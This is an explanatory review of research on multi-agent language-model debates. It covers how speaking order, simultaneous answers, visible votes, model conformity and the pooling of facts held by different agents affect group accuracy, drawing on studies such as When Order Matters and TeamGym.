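Hiding early messages is worthwhile only if those messages influence later speakers. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this in *When Order Matters* by changing only the speaking order and keeping the agents, questions and debate format the same. When a strong agent disagreed with two weaker ones, the group adopted the strong agent's answer 80% of the time if that agent spoke first and 59% if it spoke last.

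### One strong agent and two weak ones

Each team had two agents running on copies of a weak model and one running on a strong model. "Weak" and "strong" refer only to how the two models' scores compared when each answered the questions alone. Xu and colleagues paired each of five weak models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two strong ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, for ten combinations.

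The agents debated in a round-robin for four rounds, for a total of twelve messages, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Only the agent that spoke first wrote its first message without reading anyone else's. The 798 multiple-choice questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA (both graduate level), and AQuA-RAT (algebra problems).

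To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer every question alone. They then took the questions on which the weak and strong models had disagreed, and calculated

*influence of the strong agent* = *S* / (*S* + *W*)

where *S* is the number of debates that ended with the strong model's original answer and *W* is the number that ended with the weak model's. The measure leaves out debates that ended with a third answer, because neither side had started with it. About 45% of all questions counted.

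The weak agents have two of the three votes, so the strong agent's answer can win only if at least one of them adopts it. Because of this handicap, an influence of 50% doesn't mean the two sides were equally persuasive. The handicap is the same in both speaking orders, so the two orders can still be compared fairly.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent last | Influence, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first |
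|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 74.8% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 45.2% | 81.1% | 49.3% | 54.0% |
| AQuA-RAT | 73.3% | 81.4% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Ten combinations tested on four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons. In all 40, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 comparisons, lower in eight and the same in two.

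Accuracy changed much less than influence. A gain of 21 points on 45% of the questions means the strong agent's answer won on about nine more questions in every hundred, but the group got only about two more right. On some of those nine questions both sides were wrong, and on others the weak side was right. Judging by the strong models' lead when working alone, the group would have got about four more right if these had been typical disagreements. Speaking first may therefore increase a strong agent's influence most on questions where its answer isn't clearly better.

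The order also mattered less when the models were further apart in ability. In the trend Xu and colleagues fitted, speaking first adds about 25 points of influence when the strong model scores 10 points higher than the weak one, with each working alone, and about 16 points when it scores 35 points higher. They found no such pattern for accuracy. Both strong models belong to Google's Gemini Flash line, so other strong models might not be as easily swayed.

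### How a right answer gets lost

One of the published debates was about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a gear to a shaft. The right answer is the diameter of the shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly on its own, while the weaker Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key.

When two copies of Flash-Lite spoke first, Flash, the stronger model, agreed with them in its first message and didn't mention the answer it had given alone. All three agents then kept the wrong answer until the end. The influence measure counts this as a win for the weaker side, even though no agent argued for the right answer.

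### Is the problem being late or being outnumbered?

A strong agent that speaks last has just read two messages, which will often agree because the same model wrote both. The agent is speaking late and also appears to be in a minority, and either could affect its influence. Xu and colleagues can't separate these two causes because they always kept the weak agents next to each other. They describe their result as the total effect of changing the order, including any resulting changes in what the agents write.

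An experiment could separate the causes by always having the strong agent speak third and changing only the two messages it reads before speaking, which the researchers would write in advance.

| What the strong agent reads | What it faces |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither an earlier answer nor a majority |
| One wrong answer, and one message of similar length with no answer | An earlier answer, but no majority |
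| Two different wrong answers | Two opponents who disagree with each other |
| The same wrong answer twice | An apparent majority |

If the strong agent lost as much influence after one wrong answer as after two matching ones, speaking late would be the main problem. If it lost much more after two, the apparent majority would matter too.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports a similar test on two small open models. Each model answered a question, read the same wrong answer from one or more named speakers, and then answered again. The models abandoned 51.3% of their right answers after reading one speaker and 67.2% after reading two, compared with 7.5% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. One speaker therefore had about three-quarters of the effect of two, which suggests that most of the influence comes from a single earlier answer.

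Making a majority larger may add little to its influence. In Hu and Qu's test, three speakers had about the same effect as two, and six had slightly less. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten other participants often swayed a model no more than five did. Models in that study readily adopted an answer close to their own but rarely adopted a distant one. This fits the idea that speaking order matters most when the two sides' answers are almost equally plausible.

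Repetition may explain some of what looks like pressure from a majority. Across six models, Hu and Qu found that repeating "The answer is X" six times without naming any speaker overturned 66.5% of right answers, compared with 57.4% when the same six lines were attributed to numbered people. Two copies of one model are likely to repeat each other, so the second copy could sway the strong agent even if it adds no new evidence.

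In these tests, the models answered the question before reading anyone else's answer, unlike a strong agent that speaks last in a round-robin. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which varied how many of six simulated peers gave a committed answer, also had the model answer first. So none of these tests measures how easily a model gives way to other answers before it has written down its own.

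### Making the late agent less agreeable

To try to help the strong agent when it spoke late, Xu and colleagues gave it a personality through its prompt. In the low-agreeableness version, they told the agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. In the high-agreeableness version, they told it to accommodate the others and move towards a compromise. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, compared with the same speaking order without a personality prompt.

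| Agents with a personality prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | +12.6 | +0.8 |

In the debate about keys, the less agreeable strong agent gave the right answer and criticized the others' reasoning, and both weak agents switched to its answer in the next round.

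Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent its highest influence in the table, but accuracy rose only half as much as when the weak agents had no personality prompt. Xu and colleagues think the weak agents contribute useful information, which they may hold back if they agree too easily. As evidence, they point out that the group scored 66.4% even when the strong agent spoke last, compared with 62.3% for the strong model alone. However, the strong agent answered four times in a debate and only once alone, so some of that gain could come from the extra attempts.

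A developer who knows which agent is strongest can let it speak first. Accuracy was 68.8% with this order, compared with 68.1% with the best personality prompt. The prompt is more useful when the developer can't choose the speaking order. If the developer is wrong about which agent is strongest, the prompt could lower accuracy, as happened when the weak agents were made less agreeable.

The gain may also depend on the prompt's wording. On one pair of models, Xu and colleagues tested a shorter prompt that told the strong agent to have low agreeableness without explaining how to behave. The group scored 74.2%, slightly below the same pair's average of 74.4% with no personality prompt.

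### Debates without a right answer

Speaking first can also help when there are only two agents, so neither faces a majority. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, ran thousands of debates in which two agents argued opposite sides of questions such as whether to ban gambling. The agent that started the discussion won significantly more than half the time with all three models they tested:

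- Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters): 69% when arguing in favour, 68% when arguing against.
- GPT-OSS (120 billion): 66% on either side.
- Mistral (24 billion): 58% in favour, 62% against.

The debate format may account for part of this advantage. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), a debate ends when one agent replies "convinced" or a moderator model decides that the two agree, so the agent that goes second may get the first chance to concede. If the agents strictly alternate, each turn after the first has the same chance of ending in a concession, and debates last eight turns on average, the agent that starts would win 54% of the time even if both were equally persuasive. The actual figures are higher, so the format probably isn't the whole explanation.

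Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two other causes. Models may anchor on the first argument they read, or their training may make them too ready to agree. The debates had no right answers, so winning one shows only that an agent persuaded its opponent.

The advantage of going first can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate four political topics. The agents gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model rated the attitude in each message from 1 to 7.

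In one experiment, three AI agents debated in all six possible speaking orders. The order significantly affected average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right if the Republican agent spoke first and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whoever had started.

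The agents in *When Order Matters* had no assigned side to defend. In a pilot test, the share of debates in which all three agents agreed rose sharply over the first few rounds and levelled off by the fourth. Once every agent has adopted the first speaker's answer, there may be no agent left to argue for a different one. The political agents had personas that led them to keep raising opposing views, which may be why the early effect wore off in their debates.

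The closing statements may also have hidden some of the effect of speaking first. Bandaru and colleagues found that agents' attitudes, especially the Republican agent's, shifted more at the end of a debate when the prompt announced closing remarks. Without that announcement, the early differences might have lasted longer.

Speaking first can also lead an agent to give away more private information. In *CalBench* (2026), agents scheduled meetings while trying not to reveal too much about their calendars. The first speaker often had to propose times before it knew how much the others would share. First speakers averaged 4.71 on the test's measure of excess privacy loss, compared with 3.78 for later speakers.

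### Why the last answer in a list can count for more

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found what looks like the opposite of a first-speaker advantage. In their debates, ten agents answered a question independently, then each read the others' answers in a list and answered again. Listing the right answers last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.2% to 90.4% with GPT-4o mini. With qwen-plus, it stayed at 94.0%. (One sentence in the paper credits the "Truth First" order, but its figures and conclusions favour "Truth Last".)

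They also ran a more extreme test with Qwen2.5-7B on three puzzles, using up to 80 answers that the model had written earlier.

| Answers in the list, in order | Accuracy across the three puzzles |
|---|---|
| 40 right | 98–100% |
| 40 right, then 10 wrong | 20–52% |
| 40 right, then 40 wrong | 0–4% |
| 40 wrong, then 40 right | 78–100% |

Ten wrong answers at the end of the list made the results much worse, even though right answers outnumbered them four to one. The test covered only three puzzles and one small model, but the effect was very large.

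This doesn't contradict the first-speaker advantage. Zhang and colleagues rearranged answers that had already been written, so the order couldn't affect their content, whereas in a round-robin the order affects what the agents write.

If the strong agent speaks first and both weak agents adopt its answer, the latest messages in the transcript repeat that answer. This helps the first speaker if models give more weight to recent messages. When the strong agent speaks last, its message is the most recent, but that doesn't help its original answer if it has already adopted the weak agents' answer. In the debate about keys, the less agreeable strong agent kept its own answer and posted it last, and both weak agents then switched to it. This is what we would expect if models give more weight to recent messages, but a single debate is weak evidence.

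Nobody can put the right answer last without knowing which one it is, so Zhang and colleagues instead put the answer most agents gave at the end of the list. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the logic puzzles only from 70.4% to 72.0%.

### Should the strongest agent speak first?

Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory of committees gives good reason for the best-informed member not to speak first, since the others may follow and keep their own evidence to themselves. Xu and colleagues found that weak agents did tend to follow a strong first speaker, as the theory suggests, but the group was more accurate when the strong agent spoke first than when it spoke last.

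One likely reason is that the strong agent gave way too easily when it spoke last. Junior-first order depends on the most capable member contradicting the group when it is wrong, but strong agents that spoke last lost 41% of the disagreements, and more than half of those on SuperGPQA. The weak agents were also copies of one model, so the group lost little independent evidence when they followed the strong agent. A team of different weak models might have had more independent evidence to lose.

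Speaking order matters less for accuracy if the agents are about equally able. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) used supporting agents that differed in their prompts and in how randomly they chose words. Accuracy was 86.9% when the agents were shuffled for every question, compared with 87.2% in the usual order. Some agents may still have had more influence than others, but that would hardly change the average accuracy if they were equally likely to be right.

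The final vote may also explain why the strong agent did better speaking first than last. Alpern and Chen's theory of majority votes also favours senior-first order over junior-first, but it predicts that with three jurors, the ablest should vote second. With one strong agent and two weak ones, the order would be weak, strong, weak, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. The strong agent would then have read only one weak agent's answer before its first message, so it wouldn't yet face an apparent majority.

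The theory doesn't clearly predict that this order would do best, though. Alpern and Chen found that senior-first order works best when jurors reveal their evidence along with their votes, and the agents in these debates gave brief reasons for their answers. The jurors also voted only once, while the agents could change their answers over four rounds.

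## Is it better for agents to speak in turn or all at once?

A developer who doesn't know which agent should speak first can have all of them answer at once, so that every first answer is independent. A round takes the same number of model calls either way, but when agents answer at once, the calls can run in parallel and the round can finish sooner.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared the two rules in more than 30,000 debates. One model almost never changed its answer when agents answered all at once, but it followed other agents more than any other model did when they spoke in turn.

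### A thousand everyday dilemmas

The debates were about posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. For each post, agents chose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post doesn't give enough information. They explained their choice in up to two paragraphs. A debate ended when all the agents agreed, or after four rounds. The researchers instructed the agents to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus.

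The main experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows what happened when pairs of them answered simultaneously.

| Pair | Debates in which each model revised its first verdict | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |

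These percentages understate GPT-4.1's resistance to changing its verdicts, because a model could revise its verdict only if the pair disagreed in the first round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the agents spoke in turn. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in one round because GPT-4.1 agreed immediately. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did. The two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently, so GPT-4.1 agreed more often than that after reading Claude's verdict, and Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's. Perhaps Claude found something to object to in GPT-4.1's reasons. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed with either of the other models about 90% of the time.

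When all three models debated in turn, they agreed on nearly every dilemma. GPT-4.1 tends to clear the poster of blame, and when it spoke first and Claude third, the group cleared the poster in over 70% of debates. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The first speaker's influence therefore depended on how soon an agent willing to disagree spoke.

GPT-4.1 seems to have stuck to its verdicts in the simultaneous debates partly because they were already in the transcript when it read the other verdict. When it spoke second in a round-robin, it read the other verdict before posting its own. Its verdicts weren't especially settled, since 13% to 15% of them differed from the first round when it judged the same dilemmas again on its own.

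### Inertia and conformity

To measure these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict *v* a score each time an agent speaks. In simplified notation, it is

*score*ᵥ = *preference*ᵥ + *dilemma*ᵥ + *a* × *own*ᵥ + *b* × *earlier*ᵥ + *c* × *current*ᵥ

The terms have the following meanings:

- *preference*ᵥ is how much the agent's model favours the verdict in general. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in about 80% of its first-round verdicts, compared with 55% for Claude.
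- *dilemma*ᵥ is how strongly the particular dilemma points to the verdict, whichever model is judging it.
- *own*ᵥ is 1 if the agent chose the verdict in the previous round and 0 if it didn't, so *a* measures inertia.
- *earlier*ᵥ counts how often other agents chose the verdict in previous rounds, so *b* measures conformity to those rounds.
- *current*ᵥ counts the agents that have already chosen the verdict in the current round, so *c* measures conformity within the round. With simultaneous responses, this count is always zero.

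The probability of each verdict is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Adding *c* to a score therefore multiplies the odds of that verdict by *e*ᶜ. This factor is called an odds ratio, and a value of 1 means no effect. The table gives the odds ratios for the three main models and for DeepSeek-V3.2, which debated each of them in separate experiments.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
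|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When one agent has already chosen a verdict in the current round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it too are about nine times as high (last column). Gemini's odds are about five times as high, Claude's hardly change, and DeepSeek's fall by half.

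An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a verdict, not its probability. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and an agent judging alone has a 20% chance of blaming the poster, which is odds of 0.25. If the agent before it blamed the poster, GPT-4.1's odds rise to 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.3, which is a probability of 70%. Gemini's probability rises to 57%, Claude's stays at about 20% and DeepSeek's falls to 11%.

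If GPT-4.1 instead answers at the same time as the other agent, clears the poster, and only then reads the opposing verdict, inertia works against a change. The odds that it blames the poster in the second round are 0.25 × 1.30 / 8.31, or about 0.04. With the same initial leaning, the model has a 4% chance of adopting the other agent's verdict if it answers first, compared with 70% if it reads that verdict first.

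The exact figures depend on the statistical model. A version that allowed inertia and conformity to strengthen each other fitted the data better and lowered most of the estimates, but GPT-4.1 still conformed most within a round and Claude least. Claude's odds ratio fell to about 0.8, which is more consistent with its tendency to disagree after GPT-4.1 had spoken.

A developer can't predict how a model will behave in a round-robin by watching it answer simultaneously. DeepSeek, for example, had similar inertia to GPT-4.1 but moved away from the verdicts it had just read. A model that readily revises its verdicts won't necessarily help a group agree, either. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, revised its verdict in up to 45% of debates but failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of them. Sometimes it switched to another verdict that its opponent didn't share.

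Prompts changed these tendencies but didn't remove the differences between models. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents in simultaneous debates that consensus mattered as much as correctness, all three main models revised more often, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. Telling agents to convince their opponent made agreement less common in all three pairs.

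### Do newer models still conform?

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not carry over to newer ones that reason before they answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested several later models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 moral dilemmas. An agent first rated a dilemma on a seven-point scale. It then read arguments from three copies of itself, which the researchers had assigned to support or oppose its rating, and rated the dilemma again.

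The stronger models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident in their first rating when two copies opposed the agent and one supported it. When all the copies opposed the agent, the probability that GPT-5.4 gave to its first rating fell by 0.38 and Qwen-3.7-Max's fell by 0.13, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose by 0.25. Two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 (7B), gave way steadily as more copies opposed them.

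A single supporter made a large difference to GPT-5.4, but an agent in a two-agent debate can't have one, so it faces unanimous opposition whenever it disagrees. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* also found that every frontier model tested conformed under some conditions, so the problem persists in newer models.

Like the earlier conformity tests, this one had agents answer before reading anyone else's view. It therefore suggests that some newer models stand by an answer they have already given, but it doesn't measure how easily they would follow the first speaker in a round-robin.

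### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Since the Reddit dilemmas have no answer key, Sachdeva and van Nuenen could measure how agents came to agree but not whether they were right. Speaking in turn produced more agreement than speaking all at once, but much of it came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini adopting a verdict they had just read. If the second speaker nearly always copies the first, the pair's agreement adds little evidence beyond the first speaker's opinion.

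A standard formula shows how quickly copying reduces the value of a group. If *n* agents are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. Three agents with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.9 independent ones. At 0.9, they are worth 1.07.

Answering at once protects this independence only until the agents read one another's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three copies of a model answered independently, then revised their answers simultaneously over several rounds. By the end of longer debates, the three copies were equivalent to roughly one independent agent. Agents that spent the same number of rounds reconsidering their own answers stayed more independent. For two of the three models tested, debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a majority vote on the first answers, and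 the third model improved by less.

The reasons agents give for changing their minds aren't strong evidence of careful thought. In the same experiment, agents had to answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that would go on to change their answer in a debate already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer after rereading only their own work. Many of the explanations in a debate may therefore have been written after the agent had effectively made its decision.

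This makes one of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results harder to interpret. They had another model list the values behind each verdict, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and later agreed, the overlap between their values rose from 0.27 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models might have persuaded each other, or one might have changed its verdict first and then adopted the other's reasons.

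A measure of agreement can also rise when nobody changes their mind at all. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation. The models had two rounds for each event, and the experiment ran five times with different random seeds. It compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Agreement score |
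|---|---|
| Agents never see one another's messages | 0.325 |
| Agents see messages from the previous round | 0.359 |
| Agents see messages from the current round | 0.434 |
| Agents see the previous round; a judge model ranks them and silences the lowest | 0.647 |

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the final forecasts to the variance of the first ones, with negative results counted as zero. A score of 1 means all the final forecasts were the same.

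Ranking and silencing raised agreement significantly above every other arrangement. The difference in agreement between seeing messages from the current round and waiting until the next round could easily be due to chance. Agents that saw current messages referred to one another slightly more often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

The higher score probably comes more from silencing than from ranking. In the ranked arrangement, agents in the second round could read only first-round messages, so changing the order of the second round didn't change what they read. Silencing removes a forecast, which can raise the agreement score even if no agent changes its prediction. Suppose three agents predict effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points and the judge silences the third. If the other two repeat their forecasts, the agreement score is above 0.97.

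The first row of the table is another reason for caution, because agents that never saw one another's messages still scored 0.325. This is partly because the score counts random decreases in spread but treats increases as zero. The score also doesn't use the true effect on inflation, so a group that converges on a bad forecast scores as well as one that converges on a good one. If the lowest-ranked agent is the only one that is right, silencing it improves agreement but makes the answer worse.

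### Should agents see the votes?

Agents that write their answers independently may still influence one another when they vote. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult science questions. Each agent could post an answer or vote for an existing one without waiting for the others, and a new answer restarted the vote. By default, agents couldn't see earlier votes or which model had written each answer.

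When the researchers made the running votes visible, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some agents cited an answer's lead as a reason to vote for it. Showing the count in effect makes a secret ballot sequential, because late voters can follow early ones, as they do in the economists' models of herding.

Showing who had written each answer caused a different problem. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. In all 46 ties, at least one agent had voted for its own answer, and in 43 of them two or more had. GPT-5's answers also won more often, on 40.9% of questions instead of 29.8%. A developer can prevent both problems by hiding the votes until everyone has voted and replacing model names with labels such as "agent 1".

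These figures describe how the groups voted, not how often they were right. Other results from the same study show that even with the default settings, a vote can produce a wrong answer when one of the agents has the right one. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of questions, while the group got 87.4% right, not significantly more than the best single model's 85.9%. In nearly two-thirds of the group's errors, at least one agent had been right.

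### Answering alone, then talking

A hybrid rule combines both approaches, usually by collecting independent answers before a discussion. CollabEval, one of the few hybrids in the survey by Motger and colleagues, has agents evaluate something separately and then discuss it. The independent phase preserves different views and the discussion helps the group settle on one, but the software has to manage two sets of rules.

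In the moral debates, GPT-4.1 followed others readily before it had answered but hardly at all afterward. This suggests that writing an answer first would protect such a model from copying a mistake, but would also make it slower to accept a correction.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tests independent first answers most directly. In its usual set-up, three agents discussed a question in turn, so later agents could build on an earlier answer. Having every agent draft a solution before any interaction improved results by up to 3.3%. A second method, in which agents refined their answers over several rounds with limited communication, improved results by up to 7.4%. Both figures are the largest gains across several tasks, and the agents ran on Llama 3 models, which are now old. In a separate test, more rounds of discussion before voting tended to lower accuracy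 slightly.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) provide more recent evidence in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They used three small models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model answered privately, joined a chat with the other two and then, in most experiments, answered privately again. In the chat, each model posted one short message per round, in random order, until all three agreed or ten rounds had passed.

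In one experiment, the models looked at a photograph of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The average of a group's three private answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8. The answer the group agreed on in the chat was off by a factor of about 2.5, as were the models' private answers afterwards. Models that saw the others' estimates but didn't talk also improved, but by less. This suggests that talking helped more than seeing the estimates alone, although it also gave the models many more chances to think.

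Discussion also beat averaging when the models judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and when they forecast the 2026 football World Cup. The groups' World Cup forecasts were more accurate than the average of independent ones for 31 of 44 results. Overall, the groups were about as accurate as a prediction market, even though the market had much more recent information.

However, groups of three copies of the same model, the usual arrangement in AI debates, got no clear benefit from talking, either on the jars or on the papers. Gemini's own answers were also better than the mixed group's on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude's were better on the papers. Since Gemini was the weakest of the three on the papers, a developer would have had trouble choosing the best model in advance.

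Collecting answers first doesn't guarantee that a group will make good use of its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) used a similar hybrid, in which agents formed private opinions, shared them and then talked for four rounds, speaking in a new random order each round. Its title gives its main conclusion.

Even when agents answer independently, the software has to show their answers to the group in some order. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong answers at the end of a list could do great damage, but *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found a much smaller effect. In its simultaneous debates, shuffling the other agents' answers changed the rate of conformity by less than two percentage points. Shuffling the list separately for each agent needs no extra model calls and stops the same answer from coming last for everyone.

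## Which rule works best when each agent holds different facts?

In most of the debates so far, every agent had the same information, so any of them might have reached the right answer alone. In the payroll example, no agent could, because each held different facts. In such cases, independent first answers are of little use, and the agents have to bring the right facts into the transcript through discussion.

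### The hidden-profile problem

People often fail to pool what they know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) described three people choosing between two options, A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees four facts for B and three for A, and prefers B. If they pooled all their facts, they would prefer A, by seven facts to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with all the facts can see that A is better.

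Discussion may not reveal the profile, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to one person. On average, the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. Stasser and Titus also expected people to remember and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer, which would make the discussion favour B even more.

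In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. Each group still had all eight good points among its members, and the researchers had warned them that others might have different information. Only 18% of these groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred A from the start, so discussion seems to have rarely uncovered A's strengths.

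Extra turns don't help if people use them to repeat what everyone knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggested that groups might overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their problem has a provably right answer.

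*Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which each agent gets some shared information and a private clue, and reports that groups of AI agents reproduce many of the failures seen in human groups. A round-robin guarantees each agent a turn, but it doesn't ensure that the agent mentions its private clue.

### How TeamGym finds and deals out the facts

To measure how well a group pools its facts, researchers must know which facts it needs. Park and colleagues built TeamGym's problems from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software. For each question, they used the reasoning behind the right answer to pick out candidate passages, and checked that these were enough to support the answer. They then tested the passages one at a time, dropping a passage only if the answer was still certain without it.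 The remaining passages are the pivotal facts, which together are enough to support the answer and are each necessary for it.

In one problem, agents must calculate how many digital customers CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, had per billion dollars of revenue in each of three segments, and find the segment with the highest ratio. The four pivotal facts are the 47 million customers and the segments' revenues of $91.4 billion, $169.2 billion and $106.6 billion. If four agents hold one fact each, none can calculate any of the ratios alone, and the team needs all four facts to calculate all three.

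Two human raters checked 20 sets of pivotal facts. Both found every set sufficient, and for 18 sets they also agreed that every fact was necessary.

Park and colleagues then distributed the facts among the agents in different ways. Each agent might get one fact, or one agent might get all but one. The researchers could also give some facts to two agents, give one fact to every agent, or add an agent that held no pivotal fact. In every case, they checked that no agent could answer using only its own facts.

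In the original hidden profiles, Stasser and Titus arranged the shared facts to point to the wrong candidate. Not all TeamGym problems are built this way. A missing pivotal fact may just leave the question open, so a TeamGym team has a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

### What a team loses

The main experiment compared three conditions. In the first, one agent had all the pivotal facts and answered alone. In the second, each agent in a team had one fact, and an orchestrator questioned one agent at a time before giving the answer. The third used the same teams, but each agent had to find its fact in documents it received. The table shows the average success of eight models.

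| Source | One agent with all the facts | Team with one fact each | Team with facts inside documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Tax cases | 63.6% | 37.2% | 8.1% |
| Company filings | 59.2% | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| Medical records | 79.3% | 44.8% | 12.5% |
| Questions about software | 49.2% | 34.8% | 8.2% |
| Average of all 12 sources | 63.4% | 40.5% | 20.6% |

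Spreading the facts over a team lowered success by 22.9 percentage points. Putting the facts inside documents lowered it by another 19.9.

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the CVS problem alone, but its team failed in both of the other conditions. When each agent had one fact, the orchestrator asked 15 questions and got 15 empty replies. When the agents had documents, one attached a revenue figure to the wrong segment, and later agents came to agree that they didn't have enough information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the problem in all three conditions.

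Stronger models also solve fewer problems when the facts are split across a team, but the drop is smaller. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight, solved about 94% of problems alone and 78% as a team of agents with one fact each, averaged over the 12 sources. The 94% is somewhat inflated because Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once when it had all the facts. On the tax cases, its success rate fell only from 93% to 91% when they split the facts across a team, but it dropped to 22% with documents.

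Some of the loss comes from formatting. On the legal problems, 276 discussions with teams ended without a usable answer because the software couldn't read an agent's reply, and the two Claude models produced 250 of these failures. Without the Claude models, one legal gap shrinks from 25.5 to 20.4 points and the other from 18.9 to 17.1, so most of the loss remains.

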